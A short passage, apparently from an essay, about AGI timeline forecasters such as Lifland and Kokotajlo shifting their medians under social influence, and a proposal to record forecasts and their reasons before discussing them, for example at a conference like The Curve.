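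Finally, people should write down their forecasts and their reasons before they discuss them. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 during 2024, and he no longer remembers exactly why, though he thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he mostly credited an argument developed by Lifland and a colleague, but suspected that recent events had made him more willing to accept it. Few forecasters are this candid about what influenced them, and a record made at the time is more reliable than memory.

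The organizer of a conference like The Curve could collect anonymous forecasts, show everyone the spread before the first talk, and ask again at the end. Anyone whose forecast had changed would have to name the argument that changed it or admit that they couldn't think of one.
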